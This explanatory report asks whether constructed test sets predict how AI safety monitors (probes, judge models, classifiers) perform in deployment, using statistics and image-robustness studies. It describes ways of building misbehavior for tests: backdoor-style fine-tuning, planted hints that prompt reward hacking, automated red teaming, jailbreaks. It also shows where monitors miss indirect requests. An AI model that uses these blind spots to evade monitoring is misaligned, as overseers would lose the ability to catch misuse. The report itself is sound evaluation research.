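# Do synthetic tests predict how AI safety monitors perform in deployment?

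## Safety monitors, synthetic tests and natural shift

A safety monitor watches an AI model at work and raises an alert when the model receives a harmful request, misbehaves or makes an error. Developers of chatbots and coding agents use monitors to catch people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Engineers also build them for self-driving cars and drones, where the model interprets camera images and could fail to recognize a pedestrian.

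Before release, a developer has to judge how many failures a monitor will catch. The obvious test is to run it on real failures, but these are scarce. If one conversation in 10,000 involves serious misuse, a team that wants 100 real cases must search about a million conversations, and somebody has to read them closely enough to tell an attacker from a student of computer security. Searching only the conversations that an older monitor flagged is quicker, but it mostly finds the kinds of misuse that monitor could already catch. A handful of cases is too few for a precise estimate. If a monitor catches 8 of 10 known failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. Outside researchers have even less data, because the logs of deployed systems are mostly private.

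Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) say in *AutoMonitor-Bench* that the key challenge in measuring monitors is the lack of reliably labeled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say the same about deception detectors in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Developers therefore test mostly on failures that people or other models have constructed. They test AI models themselves in a similar way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the industry's pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and real prompts that testers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

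Any synthetic test differs from the traffic the monitor will receive in deployment. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it later receives. Deployed safety classifiers rely on the assumption that future inputs will resemble those used to calibrate them, which *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calls stationarity. Whether a synthetic test predicts anything about deployment depends on how the test differs from deployment traffic and on what the monitor looks at.

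### What monitors read

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, a monitor can observe a language model's prompt, actions, final output, internal activations and chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer.

An activation probe works on the internal activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), and these numbers are the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property of the input from them. In the simplest design the probe multiplies the activations x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

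score = σ(w · x + b)

To score a whole message, the probe can average w · x over all the tokens or look for the stretch of tokens where it is highest. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) stress that this adds little computation, because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway and the only extra work is running the probe. More elaborate probes carry a memory from token to token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one at the AI developer Reflection AI and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors, and updates its score with every token so that it can raise an alert in the middle of a reply.

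The second common design gives the transcript to another language model with instructions for judging it. Kramár and colleagues attach each request to a fixed detection prompt and parse the model's answer into a verdict. The judges in Yang and colleagues' benchmark receive a task and a solution, sometimes with the reasoning that led to it, and decide whether the solution contains misbehavior. Such a judge needs no training examples of its own, but running a second model on everything it checks takes a lot of compute. It can also read the chain of thought, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents as a promising addition to monitoring actions and final outputs.

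The trained text classifier, which falls between the probe and the prompted judge, is a language model that developers fine-tune specifically for monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several that the AI company Anthropic has built. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, the output classifier reads only the reply, and the exchange classifier reads both. Reading both matters when a user asks for a dangerous recipe in code words, because the reply alone may look harmless. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic data.

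Monitors for image classifiers come from older work in safety engineering and look for the classifier's mistakes rather than for misuse or deception. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) sort external monitors by whether they analyze the incoming image, the classifier's internal representation of it, or the classifier's output. Many of these monitors actually detect unfamiliar images. They warn against equating unfamiliar images with errors, since a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about an ordinary one. A test of an error detector should therefore count the classifier's errors. This is easy when the images are correctly labeled, but tests of monitors for misuse and deception have no such convenient labels.

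### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most monitors produce a score and trigger an alert when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. Two rates then describe the monitor's performance. The table below gives invented counts for 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

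Recall is the share of true failures that the monitor flags, here 80/100, or 80 percent. The miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 99/9,900, or 1 percent.

Lowering a monitor's threshold never lowers recall or the false positive rate and can raise both, so recall means little without the false positive rate. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate first. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall with the false positive rate held below 10 percent. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that the monitor flags at most 1 or 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, then use the same thresholds on other data. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of errors, in which the false positive rate on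 everyday traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate on attacks.

Pramod and colleagues also note that misuse is rare in the world and common in benchmarks. This difference doesn't change recall or the false positive rate as long as the harmful and harmless cases themselves stay the same, but it means that a much larger share of the alerts people review in deployment are false. In the table, nearly half of the alerts are real (80 of 179). If the same monitor ran on a million conversations that included the same 100 harmful ones, it would raise the same 80 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

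Because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, a developer can estimate a monitor's false positive rate from real conversations without labeling each one. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Developers have no equivalent shortcut for estimating recall, which requires known failures, so they depend most on constructed examples there.

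### Synthetic perturbations and natural shifts

The terms for how test data differ from deployment data come largely from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images specifically to test robustness, and natural if the dataset uses only unmodified images.

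A tester who adds random noise, blur or simulated fog to a photograph of a dog has made a synthetic perturbation. The tester knows exactly what changed, can make the change stronger or weaker, and can apply it to a million other photographs. A moderate change also keeps the correct label the same, since the picture still shows a dog. Taori and colleagues use ImageNetV2 as an example of natural shift. Researchers gathered this new set of photographs to reproduce the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. Nobody altered the new photographs, but they differ from the old ones in ways that no one specified and that may be hard to name. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that learned from summer scenes and then encounters people in winter clothes.

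Text can also shift synthetically or naturally. Swapping letters within the words of a request is a synthetic perturbation. Kramár and colleagues ran another synthetic test by applying a list of known jailbreaks (fixed rewritings of a prompt, such as adding a particular string of characters at the end) to every harmful request in a set. They also tested a natural shift by training probes on traffic from one Google product and testing them on traffic from another, where people use the model for different tasks.

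Some tests are partly synthetic and partly natural. Kramár and colleagues wanted very long harmless prompts, so they took real coding requests and added artificial context, consisting of whole codebases that Google's Gemini model had reproduced from memory. The resulting prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. ImageNet-A, another collection in Taori and colleagues' study, consists of unedited photographs, but its makers kept only those that one classifier got wrong. Williams and colleagues start from real ChatGPT conversations and have an unreleased model write the next reply.

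### How researchers construct misbehavior

Adding noise to a photograph at least begins with a photograph. In tests of monitors the failure itself is often artificial. Researchers have several ways of producing one:

- Experts write it, as when cybersecurity specialists supplied Kramár and colleagues with short, labeled attack requests.
- A model plays a part, usually because researchers have placed it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception.
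- Researchers train a model to misbehave, for instance by fine-tuning it to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice, an example that Smith and colleagues discuss.
- An AI agent acts in a simulated environment, where a language model invents the results of the agent's commands and no real server or mailbox exists.
- An automated red teamer, which is a second model playing the attacker, tries one approach after another until the target model does something harmful.

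In practice these methods are combined. The red teamer that Alfano and colleagues built can return a conversation to an earlier point and try a different continuation, or replace the result of a command before the target sees it. Some of its targets act in real software containers and others in simulated ones. Another language model then labels each part of the conversation as harmful or harmless. Parts on which its lines of reasoning disagree are excluded from the test, which removes some of the borderline cases that a deployed monitor would face. Of the 6,282 conversations in the main test set, 3,277 come from deployment data, 2,145 from the synthetic campaign and 860 from outside vendors.

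Yang and colleagues instead build part of their benchmark by planting a hint in the task, such as a suggestion that the grading has a loophole. They keep the tasks for which they can obtain both an answer that exploits the loophole and an honest one. All these procedures produce many examples, but researchers disagree about whether a model that follows a script or a hint is doing the same thing as one that misbehaves unprompted.

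### What it means for a test to predict

A developer might want a test to make several kinds of prediction. In level prediction, the test score matches the score in deployment. In ranking prediction, the test puts monitors in the same order as deployment does. In gain prediction, an improvement on the test brings an improvement in deployment. The invented figures below give recall at the same false positive rate for four monitors, one of them measured before and after further training.

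| Monitor | Recall on the constructed test | Recall in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 50% |
| B after more training | 93% | 50% |
| C | 81% | 79% |
| D | 80% | 82% |

The test is off by 35 points for both A and B, but it correctly ranks A above B. A developer who only has to choose between them can rely on it. Someone who has promised a regulator that A misses 5 percent of attacks has a serious problem, because A misses 40 percent in deployment. Further training raises B's score by eight points on the test and not at all in deployment, perhaps because B learned the habits of whoever wrote the test cases, but A still ranks above B. For C and D, the test is within two points of the deployment result for both monitors, but it ranks the worse one higher.

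A test that predicted the level exactly would also settle the other two questions, but real tests have errors, so each kind of prediction needs its own evidence. Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction for forecasts of model misbehavior. They separate directional accuracy (whether the rate rose or fell as predicted) from rate calibration (how close the predicted rate was), and regard calibration as the more ambitious aim. Rankings need particular care because a monitor built on a more capable model may do better on every test, whatever the test measures. Robustness researchers try to remove this influence by computing effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

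Research on image classifiers is relevant to safety monitors because most monitors are also classifiers. A probe or a fine-tuned text model gives an input a score, then uses the score to assign one of two labels. Yang and colleagues also treat the prompted judge as a binary classifier, with a miss rate and a false alarm rate. The research on image classifiers is also larger in scale. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions, whereas Yang and colleagues compared 22 monitors and Pramod and colleagues compared 17 configurations.

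Still, applying findings about image classifiers to monitors relies on an analogy that needs testing. Blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, but people may disagree about how to label a constructed example of deception. Monitors also face adversarial users, who can rephrase a refused request and try again, whereas the photographs in a test set don't adapt to the classifier.

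## When a constructed test can predict in theory

A monitor rarely catches every kind of failure equally well. Suppose the failures on a test fall into types, such as requests that state a harmful aim outright and requests that only imply it. The monitor's overall recall is then a weighted average of its recall on each type:

recall = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

Here s₁ is the share of failures that belong to type 1 and r₁ is the monitor's recall on that type. The shares add up to 1. The formula also holds in deployment, but the shares there may be very different. The invented figures below show how this can affect a comparison of two monitors.

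| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on explicit failures | 98% | 85% |
| Recall on subtle failures | 40% | 70% |
| Overall recall on a test with 90% explicit failures | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| Overall recall in a deployment with 30% explicit failures | 57.4% | 74.5% |

A scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 40 = 92.2 percent on the test and 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 40 = 57.4 percent in deployment. The ranking reverses even though each monitor's score on each type of failure stays the same. A scores higher than B when more than about 70 percent of failures are explicit, and lower when fewer are. If one monitor did better on both types, changing the share of each type could not reverse the ranking.

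Gains in test score can mislead in the same way. Raising A's recall on explicit failures from 98 to 100 percent adds 1.8 points to its test score and 0.6 points in deployment. Raising its recall on subtle failures from 40 to 50 percent adds 1 point on the test and 7 in deployment. A team that chose between these improvements by test score would pick the first, although the second helps more in deployment.

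Real monitors can differ enough that the mix of requests in a test determines which one scores higher. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. With thresholds set to flag 1 percent of harmless conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 percent of the indirect versions and 94 percent of the blunt ones, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59 and 76 percent. On a test that mixed only indirect and blunt requests, Llama Guard 3 would therefore score higher if more than about 71 percent were blunt. The model the monitors were meant to protect answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. A test made of blunt requests would therefore mostly measure how well monitors catch requests that the model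 would refuse anyway.

Medical researchers call this kind of variation the spectrum effect and have written about it since 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 97 percent when researchers compare infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from the orthopaedic clinic, but 72 percent in the general population. Most diagnostic errors occur in borderline cases, and studies that recruit obviously sick patients include few of these. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* reports evidence of the effect in real tissue samples examined for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Researchers who construct examples of misbehavior and then discard those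 that are hard to label could inflate recall in the same way.

### Reweighting the test

If only the shares change, a developer can correct the test score. Let t be a type's share of the test failures, d its share of the deployed failures and r the monitor's recall on it. Then

deployment recall = sum of d × r = sum of t × (d/t) × r

so each test case should count d/t times. In a test with 900 explicit and 100 subtle failures, each explicit case counts one third and each subtle case counts seven times. Monitor A caught 882 explicit cases and 40 subtle ones, which now count as 294 and 280. The total is 574 out of 1,000, the correct figure for deployment. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and pollsters make similar adjustments when their sample doesn't match the electorate.

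The division by t only works if every deployed type appears in the test. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this requirement sufficient support. If 20 percent of deployed failures belong to a type that the test leaves out, the test contains no information about them. Suppose monitor A would catch 57.4 percent of the other 80 percent. Its overall recall could then be anywhere from 45.9 percent, if it misses every case of the new type, to 65.9 percent, if it catches them all.

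Having few test cases of one type is a milder form of the same problem. Reweighting makes A's score depend mostly on 100 subtle cases, which raises its standard error from less than one percentage point to about 3.4. With only ten subtle cases, the standard error would be about 11 points.

A constructed test can leave out some details of the deployment data and still predict performance. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets developers write simple rules that sort examples into groups, for instance by whether a sentence contains the word "not", and then reweights by group. Two datasets can then differ completely in some feature without spoiling the estimate, provided that the feature doesn't affect performance. In the paper's experiments, this method reduced estimation error by up to a factor of three compared with standard importance weighting. It works less well when developers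 overlook a difference that affects performance. In Karne's data, for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26 percent of the indirect requests that the model refused and 4 percent of those that the model answered. A developer who sorted requests only by explicitness would put both kinds in the same group and estimate a single recall for them.

Reweighting also requires the deployment shares. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate such shares with an imperfect classifier. Suppose a classifier marks as explicit 95 percent of the explicit failures on the test and 20 percent of the subtle ones. If it marks 42.5 percent of deployed failures as explicit, the true explicit share x must satisfy

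0.95x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.425

which gives x = 0.30. The classifier's mistakes do no harm as long as it makes them at the same rates in deployment.

This method needs a representative sample of deployed failures, which developers seldom have, though they don't have to sort the failures by type first. They could instead apply the method to all traffic to estimate how many sessions are failures, but then tiny errors in the assumed false positive rate matter. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad and the monitor's recall is 90 percent. If its false positive rate is 1.01 percent but the developer believes it is 1 percent, the developer will estimate about two bad sessions in 10,000, twice the true number.

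### What the labels mean

The calculations so far assume that a given type of failure looks the same on the test and in deployment. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. In their example, more patients have pneumonia during an outbreak, but its symptoms don't change. The usual alternative is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. That assumption fails in the outbreak, because a cough is now more likely to mean pneumonia.

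A developer who sees only unlabeled traffic can't always tell the two apart. Suppose a crude monitor flags every message that contains exploit code. The first column below describes a labeled test of 1,000 messages. In deployment, the share of messages with exploit code doubles, and the other two columns show two ways this could happen.

| | Test | Deployment under covariate shift | Deployment under label shift |
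|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with exploit code | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Attacks with exploit code | 50 | 100 | 162.5 |
| Attacks without exploit code | 50 | 44.4 | 162.5 |
| Recall | 50% | 69% | 50% |

The developer would see the same traffic in both cases, with 200 messages containing code and 800 without. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result that even perfect knowledge of the labeled test distribution and the unlabeled deployment distribution doesn't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment, unless some further assumption fixes how labels relate to inputs there. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study which assumptions of this kind are necessary for learning across domains.

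These are worst-case results, and Garg and colleagues still found a method that often works. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on the test, then use the share of deployment examples above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. Across image and text datasets with both synthetic and natural shifts, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, overall accuracy is nearly useless for a safety monitor, because if one session in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that never raises an alert is 99.99 percent accurate.

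A more basic problem arises when the test's labels record something other than the failure that matters in deployment. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, analyzes this case using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Xiao considers a detector that separates the test's labels perfectly, so its AUC on them is 1, and shows that if the true labels agree with the test's labels in only a share *a* of cases, at random, then in a balanced population the detector's AUC on the true labels is exactly *a*, which can be as low as zero. Reweighting can't fix this because it changes how much each case counts, not its label.

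### How far recall can move

Without knowing the types or their shares, a developer can still put a limit on the difference in recall. Let P be the distribution of constructed failures and Q the distribution of deployed ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

A monitor with a fixed threshold flags a fixed set of inputs, F. Its recall is P(F) on the test and Q(F) in deployment. TV(P, Q) is the supremum of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets of inputs S, and F is one of those sets, so the two recalls can't differ by more than TV(P, Q). Xiao gives a similar bound for AUC, which can change by at most the distance between the two sets of failures plus the distance between the two sets of harmless cases.

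For monitors A and B, the explicit share falls from 90 to 30 percent, so the distance is 60 percentage points if each type looks the same in both settings. A's recall falls by 34.8 points and B's by 9. Both drops are within the bound, but the bound guarantees only that A's recall is at least 32.2 percent.

Actual test sets usually make the bound much looser. Suppose every constructed transcript mentions the same fictional company and no real transcript does. The set of transcripts that mention the company has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any recall on real transcripts. A monitor that ignores company names might still perform equally well on constructed and real transcripts.

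In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues raise this objection to one of their own bounds. The bound limits a classifier's error in a new domain to its error in the old one, plus twice the total variation distance between the domains, plus a term for disagreement between their labels. They point out that the distance depends on every possible set of inputs, including many that no classifier of the relevant kind could pick out, and that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions.

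Their alternative considers only sets that some classifier in a chosen family can pick out. To estimate it, a researcher mixes unlabeled examples from both domains and trains a classifier to tell which domain each came from. If even the best classifier in the family does no better than chance, the divergence is near zero. The improved bound uses a version of this divergence and adds a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves across the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains, as could happen when test authors and deployment reviewers disagree about what counts as deception. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), later work also usually bounds the error in the new domain by the error in the old one and a divergence.

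A developer could train such a classifier to distinguish constructed failures from the few real ones available. If the classifier could not tell them apart, that would be somewhat reassuring, though it might only mean that there were too few real cases to learn from. Success would be hard to interpret, because the classifier may have just learned to recognize the company name. For any one monitor, only the set F matters, and measuring Q(F) requires running the monitor on real failures.

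### Sample size and rarity

Tests are also finite, so a monitor can pass one without a miss and still have a nonzero miss rate. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives m ≈ 3/n, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate after a test with no misses. By this bound, a monitor that catches all of 300 constructed attacks could still miss about 1 percent of attacks like them. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it when n is greater than 30.

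The rule applies only to the population that the developer sampled. If 30 of the 300 attacks were subtle, the monitor could still be missing about 10 percent of subtle attacks, and the test gives no bound for types of attack it left out. The cases must also be independent. A language model can turn ten attacks into 300 by rewording each 30 times, but if the monitor responds to the underlying attack rather than its wording, the effective sample is closer to ten than to 300. When Karne computed confidence intervals, he resampled whole requests, keeping the different wordings of each request together.

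The rarity of bad sessions affects the share of alerts that are real. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are bad and a monitor has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. A developer who knows the two rates and the proportion of sessions that are bad can calculate this share in advance.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even with perfect recall, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of alarms would be real. He expected the person responsible to soon stop taking the alarms seriously. He also noted that when intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm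 is almost always correct, however poor the detector. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works well.

In the example with 100,000 sessions, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009 percent for half of the alerts to be real. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need more than 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alert to be confident of a rate that low. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, shows that for a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, a single false positive in 13,000 tests, instead of none, reduces the calculated probability that a positive result is correct from 100 percent to 4.9 percent.

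### Thresholds and harmless traffic

A threshold that flags only a small share of harmless examples sits at the extreme end of their scores, where a modest shift can greatly change the false positive rate. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1 percent. If new users, longer documents or a different product raise the average harmless score by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to about 3.4 percent.

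The developer can raise the threshold to restore the 1 percent rate, but this lowers recall. If the scores of real failures have the same spread as the harmless ones and originally averaged three standard deviations above them, recall falls from 75 to 57 percent, even though the failures themselves haven't changed.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for thresholds of this kind. If a developer uses m independent harmless examples to set a threshold for a target rate q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false positive rate is at most

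q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m)

With 10,000 examples, a target false positive rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the actual false positive rate is about 2.4 percent. This limit applies only to future traffic from the same harmless population as the examples, and according to the paper, controlling false positives doesn't limit the miss rate.

Constructed harmless examples make a change of population more likely, because their author may leave out the harmless behavior that looks most like a failure. Xiao tested a detector that compares an AI agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved and treats close resemblance as a sign that the agent is passing on planted instructions. He set the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, none of which then triggered an alert. The detector then flagged 15 of 192 new replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. The broad tasks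 were the same as before, but the request templates and record formats were different. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the real failures detected from 11 of 19 to 1.

The false positive rate is also a weighted average over types of harmless traffic. Xiao found that, at its default threshold, the detector falsely flagged none of 48 ordinary acknowledgments from the first model, but 37 of 48 replies to users who had asked for a quotation. A calibration set with few quotations would therefore underestimate the false positive rate once users started asking for them.

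### Questions a developer can test

Each condition for prediction corresponds to a question that a developer can investigate with a limited amount of deployment data:

- Does every known real failure fit one of the types on the test? The developer can sort confirmed incidents into those types and count the ones that fit nowhere. If all of 60 independently discovered incidents fit, up to about 5 percent of deployed failures could still belong to a missing type.
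- How common is each type in deployment? Incidents that the monitor itself found are biased toward what it catches, so the estimate should come from random review, user reports or other independent sources.
- Is recall on a type the same for constructed and real cases? A few dozen real cases of one type are enough to reveal a large gap.
- Would the same reviewers label both sets by the same standard? They can label a shuffled mixture without knowing where each case came from.
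- Does one monitor do better on every type? If it does, and its advantage on each type carries over to real cases, a developer can choose it without knowing the shares.
- Does the threshold still flag the expected share of current traffic? The developer can check the overall alert rate every day without labels.

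## Image models scored on both synthetic and natural shifts

Researchers can test whether synthetic tests predict performance under natural shift by scoring many trained models under both kinds of shift and correlating the scores. They have done this most thoroughly with image classifiers, because hundreds of them are free to download. In 2020, Taori and colleagues collected about a billion predictions from 204 classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic perturbations poorly predicted robustness to natural shift. Later studies reported much higher correlations, partly because they measured something different.

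### The test sets

The classifiers in these studies mostly sort pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, whose standard test set contains 50,000 photographs. ImageNet-C, released in 2019, consists of the same photographs with fifteen kinds of synthetic corruption, including random noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. It became the usual measure of robustness.

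Test sets for natural shift take more work, since somebody has to find new pictures and check their labels. These are the main ones:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, gathered by the method that produced the original test set |
| ObjectNet | Objects photographed at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | Frames from videos |
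| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches, about 50 per category |

ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are still in use as tests of natural shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses all four to test CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

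### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues had to define robustness before they could calculate any correlations. In their example, one model scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent under shift, while a second scores 90 and 76 percent. The second model is slightly more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking the two by accuracy under shift would mostly reward accuracy on ordinary photographs.

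Their solution is to subtract the accuracy that one would expect anyway:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy under shift. The function β gives the shifted accuracy of a typical model with the same standard accuracy. The paper estimates β by fitting a line to the two accuracies of 78 standard models, built without special effort at robustness. The fit uses a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the line predicts 68 percent under shift for a model that scores 80 percent on the standard test, and 81 percent for one that scores 90 (both predictions are invented). The models in the example then have effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points and 76 − 81 = −5 points.

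A model can have high effective robustness (ρ) and still be a bad choice. If a training method lowers standard accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little, ρ goes up even though the model has become worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also checked whether accuracy under shift had improved.

In the linear fits, standard accuracy explained nearly all the variation in standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95), ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.95) and YTBB-Robust (0.83). All the standard models did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, but their ranking was almost identical.

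### The 2020 correlations

To score models on synthetic shifts, Taori and colleagues averaged each model's results over 38 types of corruption, and separately over several adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to make a particular model fail. They then correlated these averages with effective robustness on the natural test sets, leaving out the standard models. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

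| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with attack robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The ImageNetV2 correlations may be low partly because effective robustness varied so little between models. Among the more accurate models, the main positive outliers had effective robustness of only 1.1 to 2.1 points. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of about half a point. Testing every model on the same images cancels some of this noise, but the rest would still pull the correlation toward zero. Noise can't explain a correlation of −0.26, though, and the results on video frames suggest that corruption tests do measure something relevant to that shift.

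Robustness to some individual corruptions correlated more strongly with effective robustness on natural shifts than average robustness across all 38 did. For changes in brightness, the correlation was 0.56 on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. No corruption had a high correlation on every natural shift. On a stricter video test, which counts a model's worst answer among up to 20 neighboring frames, the correlation was 0.80 for JPEG compression and −0.64 for fog. With about 40 synthetic measures and seven natural ones, a few high correlations would occur by chance.

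Small technical choices also affected the correlations. Robustness to Gaussian blur correlated at −0.07 with effective robustness on ObjectNet when the testers blurred images in memory, and at 0.40 when they used the published ImageNet-C files. The published files were JPEG-compressed after blurring, and the two versions of the blur may differ in other minor ways. A developer using blur as a stand-in for ObjectNet would have had no reason to expect the file format to matter.

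ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other natural sets because it was built from images that one particular classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5 percent with 200 categories. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. Much of that rapid progress is an artifact of how the images were selected. A test made from the attacks that last year's monitor missed could similarly exaggerate how much this year's monitor has improved.

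### Covering more kinds of corruption

Taori and colleagues averaged over corruptions that other researchers had already proposed. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better selection of corruptions would better predict robustness to natural shifts. A benchmark can contain a dozen corruptions and still test only two or three abilities, since a model that is robust to one kind of noise is usually robust to others.

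They measured the overlap between each pair of 40 corruptions, meaning how much training on one makes a model robust to the other. A clustering algorithm then sorted the corruptions into six categories: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artifacts, color distortions and a mixed group. To check these categories, they measured the robustness of 21 models to every corruption. Robustness scores had an average correlation of 0.67 for pairs of corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for pairs in different categories.

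Next they generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each of several designs and correlated robustness on these benchmarks with robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives the average over all five.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | Categories covered | Average correlation with natural test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.716 |
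| 12 | 4 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.740 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.748 |

Among benchmarks with the same number of corruptions, those covering more categories correlated better with all five natural sets. Balance between categories also helped. When the researchers swapped corruptions so that some categories dominated a 12-corruption benchmark, the average correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

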